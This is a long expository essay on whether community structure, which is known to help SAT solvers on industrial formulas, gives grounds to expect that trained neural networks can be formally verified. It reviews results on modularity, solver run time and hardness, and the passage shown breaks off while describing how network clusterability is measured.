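# Measured modularity in trained neural networks as evidence that they can be formally verified

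## The verification problem and the argument from industrial solvers

Formal verification of a neural network is the attempt to prove that its outputs have a stated property for every input in a given set. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, a proof covers the whole set, including the inputs an adversary would look for. A program called a verifier either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. Verifiers work well on small networks but poorly on large ones. One theoretical reason is that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case.

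The logic problems from checking chip designs and software have the same bad worst case, yet programs routinely solve very large instances. One proposed explanation is that these instances are modular, meaning their variables fall into groups with many links inside each group and few between groups. Trained neural networks also show some clustering in their connections. The question is whether that clustering is evidence that verifiers can succeed on trained networks too.

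### A verification query

A verification query consists of one network, one set of allowed inputs and one property of the outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as an implication: for every input x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)). Here f is the function that the network computes, P describes the allowed inputs and Q the acceptable outputs. A standard example is local robustness, which requires that small changes to an input x̂ produce only small changes in the output:

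for all x, if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.

Other properties come from the application. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, uses networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. One of its properties is that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

A very small network shows what the verifier has to do. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, use one with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

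x₃ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1)

x₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

x₅ = −x₃ + x₄ − 1

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so each hidden neuron is either on or off. The output at the input (0, 0) is −2. If each input may move by at most 0.25, the sum inside x₃ stays between 0.75 and 1.25, so x₃ is always on, and the sum inside x₄ stays between −1.5 and −0.5, so x₄ is always off. The verifier therefore doesn't have to search through combinations of on and off neurons. The network on this set is the linear function 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 2. Its output lies between −2.25 and −1.75, so the network is robust with δ = 0.25.

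If each input can move by 0.6, the sum inside x₄ can reach 0.2, so x₄ is on for some allowed inputs and off for others. Such a neuron is called unstable, and the verifier may have to consider both cases. If x₁ ranges from −1 to 1 and x₂ from −2 to 2, both hidden neurons are unstable and there are four on/off patterns. Each additional unstable neuron can double the number of patterns, so n unstable neurons can give 2ⁿ. Any single pattern is easy to check with a linear program, because the network is linear there. Instability depends on the query, since the weights stayed the same in these examples and only the input set grew.

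Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) ran Reluplex, an early verifier, on 45 ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. If every neuron were unstable, a network of that size would have 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex still proved several properties because it could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs during the search.

### How bad the worst case is

Katz and colleagues also argued that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance. The claim was right, but the proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange took up the problem in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and set out the repairs in full in the expanded journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

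Membership in NP requires a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The original proof used the offending input itself as the certificate, without showing that its number of digits stays manageable. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Given this list, linear programming can check in polynomial time whether a matching offending input exists. The difficulty therefore lies in finding the on/off pattern. It follows that verification takes only polynomial time for networks whose number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit.

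The other direction of the proof turns a Boolean formula into a network that can reach a certain output exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. The network needs a component that restricts its real-valued inputs to 0 and 1. The component in the original proof also allowed other values. The repaired one computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

Verification remains computationally hard even for severely restricted networks. It is hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases all come from three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number). It is also hard when every node has at most two non-zero incoming weights, so sparse connections alone are not enough to make verification easy.

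NP-completeness is a worst-case property, so it does not determine how hard it is to answer the queries engineers would actually make about trained networks.

### SAT solvers and the graph of a formula

SAT is the precedent for optimism. It is the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula is true under some assignment of true and false to its variables. SAT solvers take the formula as a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several variables, or their negations, to be true. Most solvers in industrial use run a method called conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. The solver decides a value for some variable and propagates the consequences by filling in every value that a clause now forces. If this leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which decisions caused it and adds a new clause that forbids their combination. It then backtracks to an earlier decision and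 continues the search.

Duong and colleagues built a verifier, NeuralSAT, on this loop, with a Boolean variable for the on/off state of each neuron. In their example, the task is to prove that x₅ never exceeds 0 for the network above on the larger input set. The verifier looks for an input with x₅ > 0. A first rough bound gives x₅ ≤ 1, which is too loose to prove the property, so the verifier decides that x₄ is off. The output is then at most −1, a conflict that rules out two of the four on/off patterns at once. The verifier learns the clause "x₄ is on" and undoes its decision. Propagation now switches x₄ on. This requires x₁ + x₂ > 1, which keeps the sum inside x₃ at 0.5 or more. The pattern with x₄ on and x₃ off is therefore impossible, and x₃ must be on without any decision about it. With both neurons on, the maximum of x₅ over the allowed inputs is −0.5. No decisions remain to undo, so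 the proof is complete.

The learned clause saves little work on a problem this small. In a long search, it rules out the same bad combination everywhere else it would have come up, which is how clause learning cuts the search space, according to Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). Duong and colleagues report that clause learning combined with restarts let their verifier solve 53% more problems on a hard benchmark. *PICID* (2025) presents another verifier built around CDCL, partly so that it can use advances from SAT solving. Most verifiers have a different design, according to the same paper.

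The idea of modularity enters once one draws the formula as a graph. Take an example from Sälzer and Lange:

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

The formula can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause. X₁ and X₂ are each connected to every other variable, while X₀ and X₃ are not connected to each other. The graph of a formula with a million variables may contain communities, which are groups of variables with many lines within them and few between them. A neural network is already close to being a graph, with neurons as points and weights as lines, and researchers can look for communities in it with similar methods.

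### The argument

With these pieces in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Formulas from industry belong to a class that is hard in the worst case, and yet SAT solvers settle very large ones.
2. The structure of these formulas, in particular their division into communities, explains this success.
3. Trained neural networks have a similar structure.
4. A verifier can exploit that structure.
5. So the verification of trained networks may be tractable, in spite of NP-completeness.

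This is a reconstruction. The works below supply parts of it, and it would be unfair to pin the whole on any of them.

Verification researchers appeal to the first premise. Duong and colleagues point out that SAT solvers and their extensions handle many large real-world problems despite exponential worst cases, and they take this as encouragement for verifying neural networks. But they credit well-chosen combinations of algorithmic techniques, and their argument does not rely on the structure of the formulas. Katz and colleagues make a similar comparison, noting that their verifier can perform quite reasonably in practice. One can accept all of this and still reject the second premise.

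Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, come closer to an argument from structure. They propose that powerful AI should run only as code that carries a machine-checkable proof of its safety. They praise SAT solvers for their work on practical problems, and they expect that splitting a proof into parts will greatly reduce the work, since programmers already organise large programs into functions that can be checked separately. They note that language models can sometimes be decomposed into modules, but write that the inner workings of such models look "far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification". They plan instead to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary software, so any modules in the network would help with that translation.

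In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a broader programme for AI with formal guarantees. Drawing on work by Sanjit Seshia and others, they recommend modular abstractions of AI components, which have proved easier for verification tools to analyse, and compositional proofs, which break one large obligation into smaller ones about individual parts. Since many parts of an AI system have no specification of their own, a tool would have to infer both the division into parts and the contracts between them. This is close to the fourth premise. However, these parts are mainly components of a larger system, such as the perception network in a self-driving car, whereas the third premise is about groups of neurons inside one network. If two redundant components each fail with probability at most p, and fail independently, then both fail together with probability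 at most p². Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that interpretability research might make a similar calculation possible within a single network, though it would also depend on the failures being independent.

The sceptics mostly aim at the larger ambition. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe artificial general intelligence is feasible, except perhaps for designs that need an impossible amount of computation. The paper also contains the intuition that non-trivial properties of extremely complex systems are most likely beyond proof. Neither intuition addresses how structure might affect the difficulty. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety or compete with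 generally capable AI. That is an objection to the route Tegmark and Omohundro favour, and it would not show that the networks themselves are hard to verify.

Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a network of 234,136 parameters to find the centre of a toy road in images of 112 by 112 pixels, then tried to verify its robustness. Two tools could not handle the network's operations, a third stopped with an error and a fourth was inconclusive. Another tool returned bounds, but for a perturbation of 0.001 in the normalised image, it placed the horizontal coordinate of the road's centre between 9 and 107, which is most of the image's width. Bukhari and colleagues conclude that guarantees for neural networks seem qualitatively different from traditional verification. Some of their trouble was immature software,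 and they did not measure how modular the network was. The case is therefore a reason not to assume that verification will be easy, but it neither supports nor weakens the third and fourth premises.

### Three things called modularity

A good deal of the argument's appeal comes from the word "modular", which covers at least three different things.

In one sense, modularity describes a network's weights. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) defines it as the property that allows a network to be decomposed into subnetworks based on its connectivity patterns. One can measure this with only the weights and a method for finding groups, without considering what the network does.

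Modularity also has a functional sense, in which different parts of the network do different jobs. Neuroscientists usually mean this when they call the brain modular, and lesion studies are part of their evidence. The two senses can coincide. *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018) describes a network trained on synthetic data that had three independent networks built into it. The communities found in the trained weights matched those three networks, and each had relationships only with its own inputs and outputs. But the synthetic data were built with this separation, which is not guaranteed in ordinary training data.

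For a verifier, the relevant sense of modularity is independence among the constraints it must handle. Suppose that a query splits into two halves that can be settled separately, each with 20 unstable neurons. The verifier then faces at most 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ cases, about two million. If the halves interact, it may face 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. Engineers already exploit such independence in systems made of many interacting parts. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) gives an algorithm that removes subsystems from the verification task if they have already passed and their dynamics do not depend on outside states. *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (2020) proves that one can change parts of certain control structures without breaking the certificate for the whole. In both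 cases, an explicit description of the system specifies the boundaries between parts. A trained network has no such description, so somebody would have to find the boundaries and show that they hold.

Neither of the first two senses guarantees the third. The two hidden neurons in the example above have no weight between them, yet over the larger input set x₄ can be on only if x₃ is on too, because both depend on the same inputs. A graph of the weights between neurons shows which values feed into which, and it can easily miss such a constraint. A verifier also doesn't always need modularity. Both neurons were stable on the small input set, and a densely connected network with no clusters would be just as easy to verify if its neurons were stable too. Researchers usually test the third premise by looking at weights, but the fourth requires independent constraints, so the argument fails unless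 something connects the two.

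## What the evidence on community structure in SAT shows

The argument's second premise is that SAT solvers are fast on industrial formulas because those formulas have community structure. Industrial formulas do have much more of it than random ones, and it partly predicts how long a solver will take. But a formula can have very strong community structure and still be extremely hard to solve, so community structure can't be the whole explanation.

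### Measuring communities in a formula

The graph from the previous section, with a point for each variable and a line between variables that share a clause, is called the variable-incidence graph. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues, 2016) counts every clause equally by giving each a total weight of one, split evenly among its pairs of variables. A clause with three variables therefore adds 1/3 to each of three lines. The graph ignores negations, so a formula that can be made true and one that can't may have the same graph.

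Modularity, written Q, scores a division of the graph into communities:

Q = Σ over communities C of [ w(C)/W − (d(C)/D)² ]

Here w(C) is the weight of the lines inside C, and W is the weight of all lines in the graph. The degree of a point is the total weight of its lines, d(C) is the sum of the degrees in C, and D is the sum of all degrees in the graph. The first term is the share of the weight inside C. The second is the share expected if the lines were placed at random and every point kept its degree. Subtracting it gives a score of zero to the division that puts all the variables into one community, which would otherwise have a perfect score. The Q of a formula is the highest value of any division.

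For c communities of equal total degree, Q = p − 1/c, where p is the share of the weight that lies inside communities. With 90% of the weight inside communities, Q is 0.4 for two communities and 0.89 for a hundred. A high Q therefore requires many communities as well as few links between them. The four-variable formula in the previous section has a Q of zero because no way of dividing it gives a higher Q than a single community.

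Finding the best division is itself NP-complete, so researchers use programs that find a good one. Ansótegui and colleagues use the Louvain method, which starts with every variable in its own community. It moves variables one at a time into whichever neighbouring community raises Q the most. When no move raises Q, it merges each community into a single node and repeats the process on the smaller graph. The Q of the final division is a lower bound on the maximum Q.

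### Industrial and random formulas

*The Community Structure of SAT Formulas* (Ansótegui, Giráldez-Cru and Levy, 2012) measured 100 industrial formulas from a solver competition and found a Q of around 0.8 in most families. The 2016 study obtained similar results for the industrial formulas of the 2013 competition. The average Q was 0.97 for a family of hardware checks from IBM, 0.87 for planning problems and 0.56 for formulas about the hash function SHA. One family of cryptographic formulas was an exception at 0.24.

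Random formulas with three variables per clause had a modularity (Q) between 0.15 and 0.19 when they had 4.25 clauses per variable. Around this ratio, random formulas go from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable and are hardest to solve. In networks from other fields, a Q between 0.3 and 0.7 counts as strong community structure.

In nearly every family of industrial formulas, however, almost all the variables belonged to one connected component after standard simplification. A solver therefore can't solve each community separately and combine the answers, as it could with the two independent halves of the query in the earlier example.

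The contrast with random formulas also does not establish why solvers are fast on industrial ones, because the two kinds differ in more than community structure. For example, in industrial formulas a few variables occur in very many clauses while most occur in few.

### What learning does to the communities

The clauses a CDCL solver learns as it runs add lines to the graph. Ansótegui and colleagues stopped the solver MiniSat after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 conflicts and added to the formula the learned clauses it still held. Q had usually fallen only a little when they searched for communities again, but it was far lower when they kept the original communities.

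| Family of formulas | Q before search | Fresh communities, 100,000 conflicts | Original communities, 1,000 conflicts | Original communities, 100,000 conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware equivalence checking | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Planning | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Diagnosis | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| DES cipher | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

They conclude that learned clauses tend to link different communities and so destroy the original division. A solver that explicitly used communities would have to recompute them during the search.

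By contrast, the 2012 paper found that most learned clauses were local to one community. The drop after only 1,000 conflicts is also puzzling, because each clause has a weight of one, and 1,000 extra clauses should hardly change the Q of a formula with a hundred thousand. In the 2012 paper, Ansótegui and colleagues applied the original communities to the learned clauses alone. If the 2016 figures come from a similar calculation, they measure how local the learned clauses are, and values of 0.3 to 0.5 would mean that these clauses stay inside communities much more than chance predicts. The extent of the erosion is uncertain because the 2016 paper instead describes calculating Q for the whole formula with the learned clauses added.

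Communities can also be useful to a solver. Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues describe a preprocessor in the journal version of *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* that uses communities to find relevant learned clauses and adds them to the formula before the main search. This improved the performance of several solvers on industrial formulas, especially satisfiable ones. The experiment is better evidence than a correlation because the solvers gained from information about communities. But ordinary solvers never compute communities, so the experiment doesn't show that community structure is what makes them fast.

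### Communities and run time

Ordinary solvers may benefit from communities indirectly, through the way they manage memory. A solver learns around 5,000 clauses per second and has to delete many of them. Glucose chooses which to delete by their literal block distance (LBD). Each decision opens a new level, which contains that decision and all the values that follow from it by propagation. The LBD of a learned clause is the number of different levels among its variables. If a clause has ten variables but the solver set them all at two levels, its LBD is 2. Such a clause needs only a few decisions to force a value again, so Glucose keeps clauses with a low LBD.

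*Impact of Community Structure on SAT Solver Performance* (Newsham, Ganesh and colleagues, 2014) compared the LBD of learned clauses with the number of communities their variables came from. The study computed the communities of 189 industrial formulas, then ran Glucose without this information. In most formulas the two numbers were close, and LBD matched the number of communities much better than clause length did. But there were exceptions, including a formula with a Q of 0.53 whose learned clauses often spanned 15 communities and more than ten levels.

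A solver that keeps low-LBD clauses would therefore mostly keep clauses that touch few communities, even though it never uses the graph. This is a plausible mechanism for the second premise. Keeping these clauses would also let the solver concentrate on a small part of the formula at a time, but Newsham and colleagues did not show that this happens.

They also tested whether communities predict run time, using about 800 formulas from the 2013 competition and MiniSat's time on each. A regression model using the number of variables, the number of clauses and their ratio had an adjusted R² of 0.31, so it accounted for roughly 31% of the variation in the logarithm of run time, after correcting for the number of factors. A second model added Q, the number of communities and the ratio of the two, and had an adjusted R² of 0.52.

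The gain from 0.31 to 0.52 is a clear improvement, but the fit is still poor, with nearly half the variation unexplained. Many runs hit the time limit, so their recorded times are too short, and leaving them out biases the results in the opposite direction. The model's errors were also far enough from a normal distribution that Newsham and colleagues could not calculate confidence intervals. It is hard to know how much of that gain would hold on another set of formulas.

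The mixture of formulas is a further problem. The 800 included industrial, random and specially crafted ones, and Q distinguishes industrial from random formulas very well, so part of its predictive power may come from identifying the kind of formula. The regression doesn't show that, among industrial formulas, the more modular ones are easier. The coefficients don't show this either. The coefficient of Q on its own is positive, which would suggest longer run times, but Q also appears in many interactions with other factors, some with negative coefficients.

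Newsham and colleagues ran a second, more controlled experiment on about 550,000 random formulas. They varied the number of variables from 500 to 2,000, the number of clauses from 2,000 to 20,000, the number of communities from 20 to 200, and the intended Q from 0 to 1. MiniSat's average running time rose sharply when Q was between 0.05 and 0.13. They found almost the same range in a smaller sample spread evenly across values of Q.

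None of the roughly 2,500 formulas with a Q below 0.05 took more than a tenth of a second to solve, so difficulty doesn't simply rise as Q falls. Newsham and colleagues write that the result depends only on Q, not on the number of variables or clauses, but the effects of Q and the number of clauses are hard to separate. In the random formulas that Ansótegui and colleagues measured, Q fell from 0.49 at one clause per variable to 0.12 at ten, and the number of clauses per variable itself strongly affects difficulty. A very low Q may partly reflect having so many clauses that a contradiction turns up quickly. This would be consistent with the experiment, in which no satisfiable formula had a Q below about 0.11.

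### Hard formulas with good communities

*On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) proves that formulas with high Q can still be hard in the worst case. The proof uses a simple construction that turns any formula into a highly modular one.

1. Take any formula and add a new variable x.
2. For every pair of old variables y and z, add the clause (x or y or z). Every variable now shares a clause with every other. Making x true satisfies all the new clauses, so the new formula can be made true exactly when the old one can.
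3. Make c copies of the result, with different variable names in each. No clause links two copies, so each copy is a perfect community and Q is at least 1 − 1/c.

A hundred copies give a Q of at least 0.99, and the formula grows only polynomially. A fast method for all formulas with a Q that high would therefore be a fast method for SAT in general. Mull and colleagues show that the same is true of several other scores, including conductance, which depends on the share of each community's edge weight that leaves it. The construction works because each copy is as hard as the original formula, and these scores measure how well the communities are separated without measuring how hard each one is.

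The theorem on average difficulty is harder to dismiss as a curiosity than the construction, which uses formulas that nobody in industry writes. The theorem uses the community attachment model, which Giráldez-Cru and Levy designed to imitate industrial formulas. The model divides n variables into c equal communities and generates clauses one at a time. With probability p, all the variables in a clause come from one community. Otherwise they all come from different communities, which makes the clause a bridge. The expected Q is at least p − 1/c.

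Giráldez-Cru and Levy had some reason to think the model was realistic. CDCL solvers were faster than look-ahead solvers on its high-Q formulas and slower on its low-Q formulas. They are likewise faster on industrial formulas and slower on ordinary random ones.

Mull and colleagues proved that CDCL solvers nevertheless need exponential time on almost all large unsatisfiable formulas from this model, if the number of clauses grows no faster than n and the number of communities grows more slowly than n^(1/10). Their proof concerns resolution, the rule that derives (w or u) from (v or w) and (not v or u). A CDCL solver derives each learned clause by resolution, so when it finishes with an unsatisfiable formula, its learned clauses amount to a resolution proof of unsatisfiability. If all such proofs are exponentially long, the solver needs exponential time, however it chooses its variables.

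Beame and Pitassi proved in 1996 that ordinary random formulas need exponentially long resolution proofs. Their proof relies on sparsity, which means that no fairly small set of variables contains too many whole clauses. Any resolution proof that a sparse formula is unsatisfiable must include a very long clause, but a short proof would lose all such clauses once a random set of variables was fixed. Mull and colleagues extended this argument to modular formulas.

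1. Generate an ordinary random formula with many more clauses than needed. With k variables per clause, the excess is a factor slightly above c^(k−1), or just over 100 for ten communities and three-variable clauses.
2. Divide the variables at random into c communities.
3. Go through the clauses and discard some of them at random. Choose the probabilities so that each clause kept lies inside a community with probability p and is a bridge otherwise. Stop when there are enough clauses.
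4. The remaining formula has exactly the same probability distribution as one from the community attachment model.
5. Discarding clauses from a sparse formula leaves it sparse. The modular formula is therefore sparse too, and the exponential lower bound applies to it.

The limit on the number of communities comes from the first step. With too many communities, the initial formula would need so many clauses that it would no longer be sparse enough.

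Without bridge clauses, the theorem is unsurprising, because the formula is then a few large random problems side by side, each of them hard. The proof shows that, in large formulas, bridge clauses almost never help by forcing more values or creating contradictions that are easier to find.

The theorem does not fully rule out that communities matter. For a million variables, n^(1/10) is about 4. This isn't a strict cut-off, because the theorem is about growth rates, but the result is weakest for formulas with many communities, which are the most interesting industrial ones. It can't extend to communities whose size grows only with the logarithm of n, because with so many small communities, at least one would almost certainly contain a contradiction by itself, and that contradiction would have a short proof.

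Communities might also reduce an exponential run time without making it polynomial. Mull and colleagues give the example of a drop from 2 to the power n^(1/2) to 2 to the power n^(1/4). For 10,000 variables, that reduces about 10³⁰ steps to about a thousand, and engineers would reasonably regard the problem as solved.

Their experiments with MiniSat suggest that community size affects run time much more than formula size does. On generated formulas with an expected Q of at least 0.8, run time still grew exponentially with community size. But at a community size of about 270, formulas with 165,000 variables took only about three times as long as formulas with 3,000 variables.

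### Communities within communities

*On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (Li, Chung and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by applying the Louvain method to the whole graph, then to each resulting community, and so on until no community has a worthwhile division left. This produces a tree, and the communities at its ends are called leaf communities. Other quantities of interest are the depth of the tree, the number of parts each community divides into, and the number of edges between those parts.

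Repeated division can find small communities that a single division misses. Li and colleagues prove this for a ring of tightly connected groups, each joined to the next by one edge. The groups are the obvious communities, but the division with the highest Q merges many neighbouring groups. Dividing the merged communities again recovers the original groups.

They then collected 10,869 formulas from five classes (verification, cryptography, random, crafted and the "agile" track of the SAT competition). They computed 49 features of each formula and ran the solver MapleSAT on it for up to 5,000 seconds. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, identified a formula's class with 99% accuracy.

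Another random forest predicted the logarithm of run time with an R² of 0.83. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical SAT Formulas*, another version of the paper by Li, Chung and colleagues, gives an adjusted R² of about 0.85. Models trained on one class at a time reached 0.94 for the agile track, 0.85 for crafted formulas, 0.81 for random ones and 0.74 for verification, but only 0.48 for cryptography.

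These scores are much higher than the 0.52 from the earlier regression, but they aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues used only 1,880 of the 10,869 formulas in the run-time model, after removing every formula that hit the time limit and every formula that the solver finished almost at once. The model therefore predicts how long a solver takes when it succeeds within the limit, and gives little information about which formulas it can't solve in time. They also describe the R² as a share of the variation in the training set, so predictions for new formulas may be worse. Two of the five most predictive features, the number of clauses per variable and a measure called mergeability, aren't measures of communities.

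The cryptographic formulas are a particular problem for the second premise. MapleSAT left 3,496 of the 4,903 undecided, and Li and colleagues don't know why this class is so hard. Weak community structure is unlikely to be the reason in general, since Ansótegui and colleagues measured a modularity (Q) between 0.56 and 0.95 in five of their six cryptographic families.

For a more controlled test, Li and colleagues built a generator that joins small random formulas into larger ones, level by level. Increasing the size of the leaf communities from 15 variables to 20 raised the solving time from about 5 seconds to more than 5,000, and increasing the depth from 4 levels to 5 raised it from 0.03 seconds to more than 5,000. However, either change also makes the whole formula bigger if nothing else changes, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of structure from that of size. The generated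 formulas are also more regular than industrial ones, because their leaves all have the same size and depth.

### What the theorem on expanders excludes

The theoretical result of Li and colleagues concerns expanders, which are graphs where separating any set of up to half the points from the rest requires cutting a number of edges at least proportional to the size of the set. Known proofs that a formula needs exponentially long resolution proofs rely on expansion somewhere in its graph, so the usual way of proving a formula hard doesn't work if it contains no large expander.

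Li and colleagues show that a sufficiently good hierarchy rules out expanders of a given size. The hierarchy's depth must grow no faster than the logarithm of n, its leaves must be small, and the number of edges between the parts of every large community must be a vanishing fraction of the expander's size.

Suppose the graph contains a large expander. The smallest community that contains nearly all of it is too big to be a leaf, so it divides into parts. Because this is the smallest such community, none of its parts contains nearly all of the expander. The division therefore cuts the expander into substantial pieces, which requires many edges between the parts. But the hierarchy has few such edges, so the large expander can't exist.

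It is less clear that industrial formulas meet these conditions. According to one version of the paper, the number of edges between top-level communities in verification formulas grows more slowly than the number of variables. According to the other, it grows in proportion to the number of variables, though with a much smaller constant than in random formulas. Only the slower growth would help rule out an expander that takes up a constant share of the graph.

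Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't prove that a formula is easy. Smaller expanders can remain, and Li and colleagues construct formulas with good hierarchies whose shortest resolution proofs still grow faster than any polynomial. They describe these formulas as highly contrived and take that as a sign that the hierarchy avoids far more hard cases than Q alone. That inference is reasonable as a guide to research, but how easily someone can invent a counterexample doesn't show how often hard formulas occur in practice.

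### Treewidth and backdoors

Two older explanations, treewidth and backdoors, have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. When it is small, an algorithm can work through the formula piece by piece and remember only a few variables at each boundary, so SAT can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed treewidth. A backdoor is a set of variables that, once assigned, let simple propagation settle the rest of the formula. Trying about a million assignments is enough to solve a formula with a known backdoor of 20 variables.

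Both give guarantees, but neither predicts the run time of CDCL solvers well. Small treewidth makes a formula easy for an algorithm designed to use it, which CDCL isn't. Large treewidth doesn't make a formula hard either. Li and colleagues cite work by Mateescu in which some industrial formulas were easy despite their large treewidth, and later work in which treewidth alone correlated poorly with solving time.

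A small backdoor, likewise, helps only if the solver branches on the variables in it. The same formula can have both small and large backdoors, so we can't tell from the existence of a small one which variables a solver will use. The evidence on backdoors is also limited. Mull and colleagues mention experiments that found a correlation between backdoor size and CDCL performance, but estimating that size takes so much computation that the experiments may not represent large industrial formulas. Li and colleagues judge the correlation to be weak.

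A related measure, h-modularity, combines some features of both approaches. Ganian and Szeider proved that formulas with suitable h-modularity values are tractable. But their algorithm is very different from CDCL, and Mull and colleagues know of no evidence that industrial formulas have such values.

### Three tests for a structural explanation

Li and colleagues propose three tests that a structural explanation of solver performance should pass before theorists spend time on it. The structural measure should fall in one range for industrial formulas and another for random or crafted ones. It should correlate with run time. It should also hold up in a scaling study, in which researchers change one aspect of the structure, keep the rest of the formula as constant as possible and measure the effect on the solver. They call these tests a bare minimum because the results can still depend on the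 choice of solver and benchmark.

Ordinary modularity passes the first test easily. Its correlation with run time is moderate and comes from a regression with serious problems. Its effect in controlled experiments is inconsistent, since random formulas are easy both above and below a narrow band of Q. The hierarchical measures correlate more strongly with run time, but that result excludes the hardest formulas, and the scaling study of these measures changes formula size along with structure.

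The same tests apply to the claim that clusters make neural networks easier to verify. The first requires showing that trained networks are both more clustered than random ones and easier to verify. The second requires a correlation between clustering and the verifier's run time. The third requires an experiment that changes the clustering while keeping the network's size and accuracy about the same.

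The further goal is to prove a bound on a solver's run time that holds for every formula whose structure falls within a stated range. Treewidth and backdoors have such bounds for suitable algorithms, but they are poor predictors of CDCL solvers' run time. Community structure predicts run time better but has no such bound. As of 2021, Li and colleagues knew of no measure that both predicted run time well and came with a proved bound for a large share of industrial formulas.

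## How to measure the clusterability of a trained network

Applying these tests to a neural network requires a score for how clustered the network is. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) compute such a score from the weights, without running the network on any data. They turn the network into a graph, divide the graph into clusters, measure how much of the weight crosses between clusters, and compare the result with that for copies of the network with shuffled weights.

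### From network to graph

In a simple layered network, every neuron becomes a node in a graph, including the inputs and outputs. Each edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them. The graph leaves out biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums. It also leaves out neurons whose weights are all zero, which often appear after pruning (removing most of a network's weights during training).

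A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image. In its graph, each node is a channel, which holds the output of one filter across the image. The weight of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights that connect them. Filan and colleagues also tried the square root of the sum of squares and got similar results. They omit the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end. If the network uses batch normalization, which rescales channels between layers, they rescale the edge weights to match.

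### The normalized cut

The volume of a cluster, vol(X), is the sum of its neurons' degrees. W(X, X̄) is the weight of the edges between X and the rest of the graph. For k clusters, the normalized cut is

n-cut(X₁, …, X_k) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

A low n-cut means that little weight leaves the clusters. The n-cut divides by volume because the cut with the least weight often just separates one node from the rest, as *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) points out. The tutorial's definition puts a factor of ½ in front of the sum, so n-cuts from different papers can differ by a factor of two.

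Suppose a network has four inputs and four hidden neurons. Inputs 1 and 2 connect to hidden neurons 1 and 2, and inputs 3 and 4 to hidden neurons 3 and 4, all with weights of 2. The other eight weights are 0.25. The edges within each of the two obvious clusters have a total weight of 8, and the edges between the clusters have a total weight of 2. An internal edge counts towards the degrees of both its ends, so each cluster has a volume of 2 × 8 + 2 = 18. The n-cut is 2/18 + 2/18 ≈ 0.22.

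Filan and colleagues give an intuitive reading of this number. If we split every edge into two stubs, one at each end, we can choose a cluster uniformly at random and then choose one of its stubs with probability proportional to weight. The probability that the stub's edge leads out of the cluster is n-cut/k. In the example this is 0.11, which matches the share of the network's weight that crosses between the clusters (2 out of 18).

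The n-cut can also be interpreted using a walker who moves between nodes, choosing each edge with probability proportional to its weight. According to *Unsupervised spectral learning* (2012), the n-cut is the sum, over the clusters, of the probability that a walker inside the cluster leaves it on the next step. The tutorial proves this for two clusters in graphs that are not bipartite. A layered network is bipartite because every edge joins an odd-numbered layer to an even-numbered one, so a walker alternates between the two forever. But the proof uses only one step, so the result still holds if the walker starts at each node with probability proportional to its degree.

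### Finding the clusters

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so Filan and colleagues use an approximate method called normalized spectral clustering.

1. Put the edge weights in a matrix A and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D.
2. Compute the normalized Laplacian, L = D⁻¹(D − A).
3. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, so every neuron becomes a point in k-dimensional space.
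4. Group the points into k clusters with k-means, a standard method that puts each point with the nearest of k centres and adjusts the centres until they settle.

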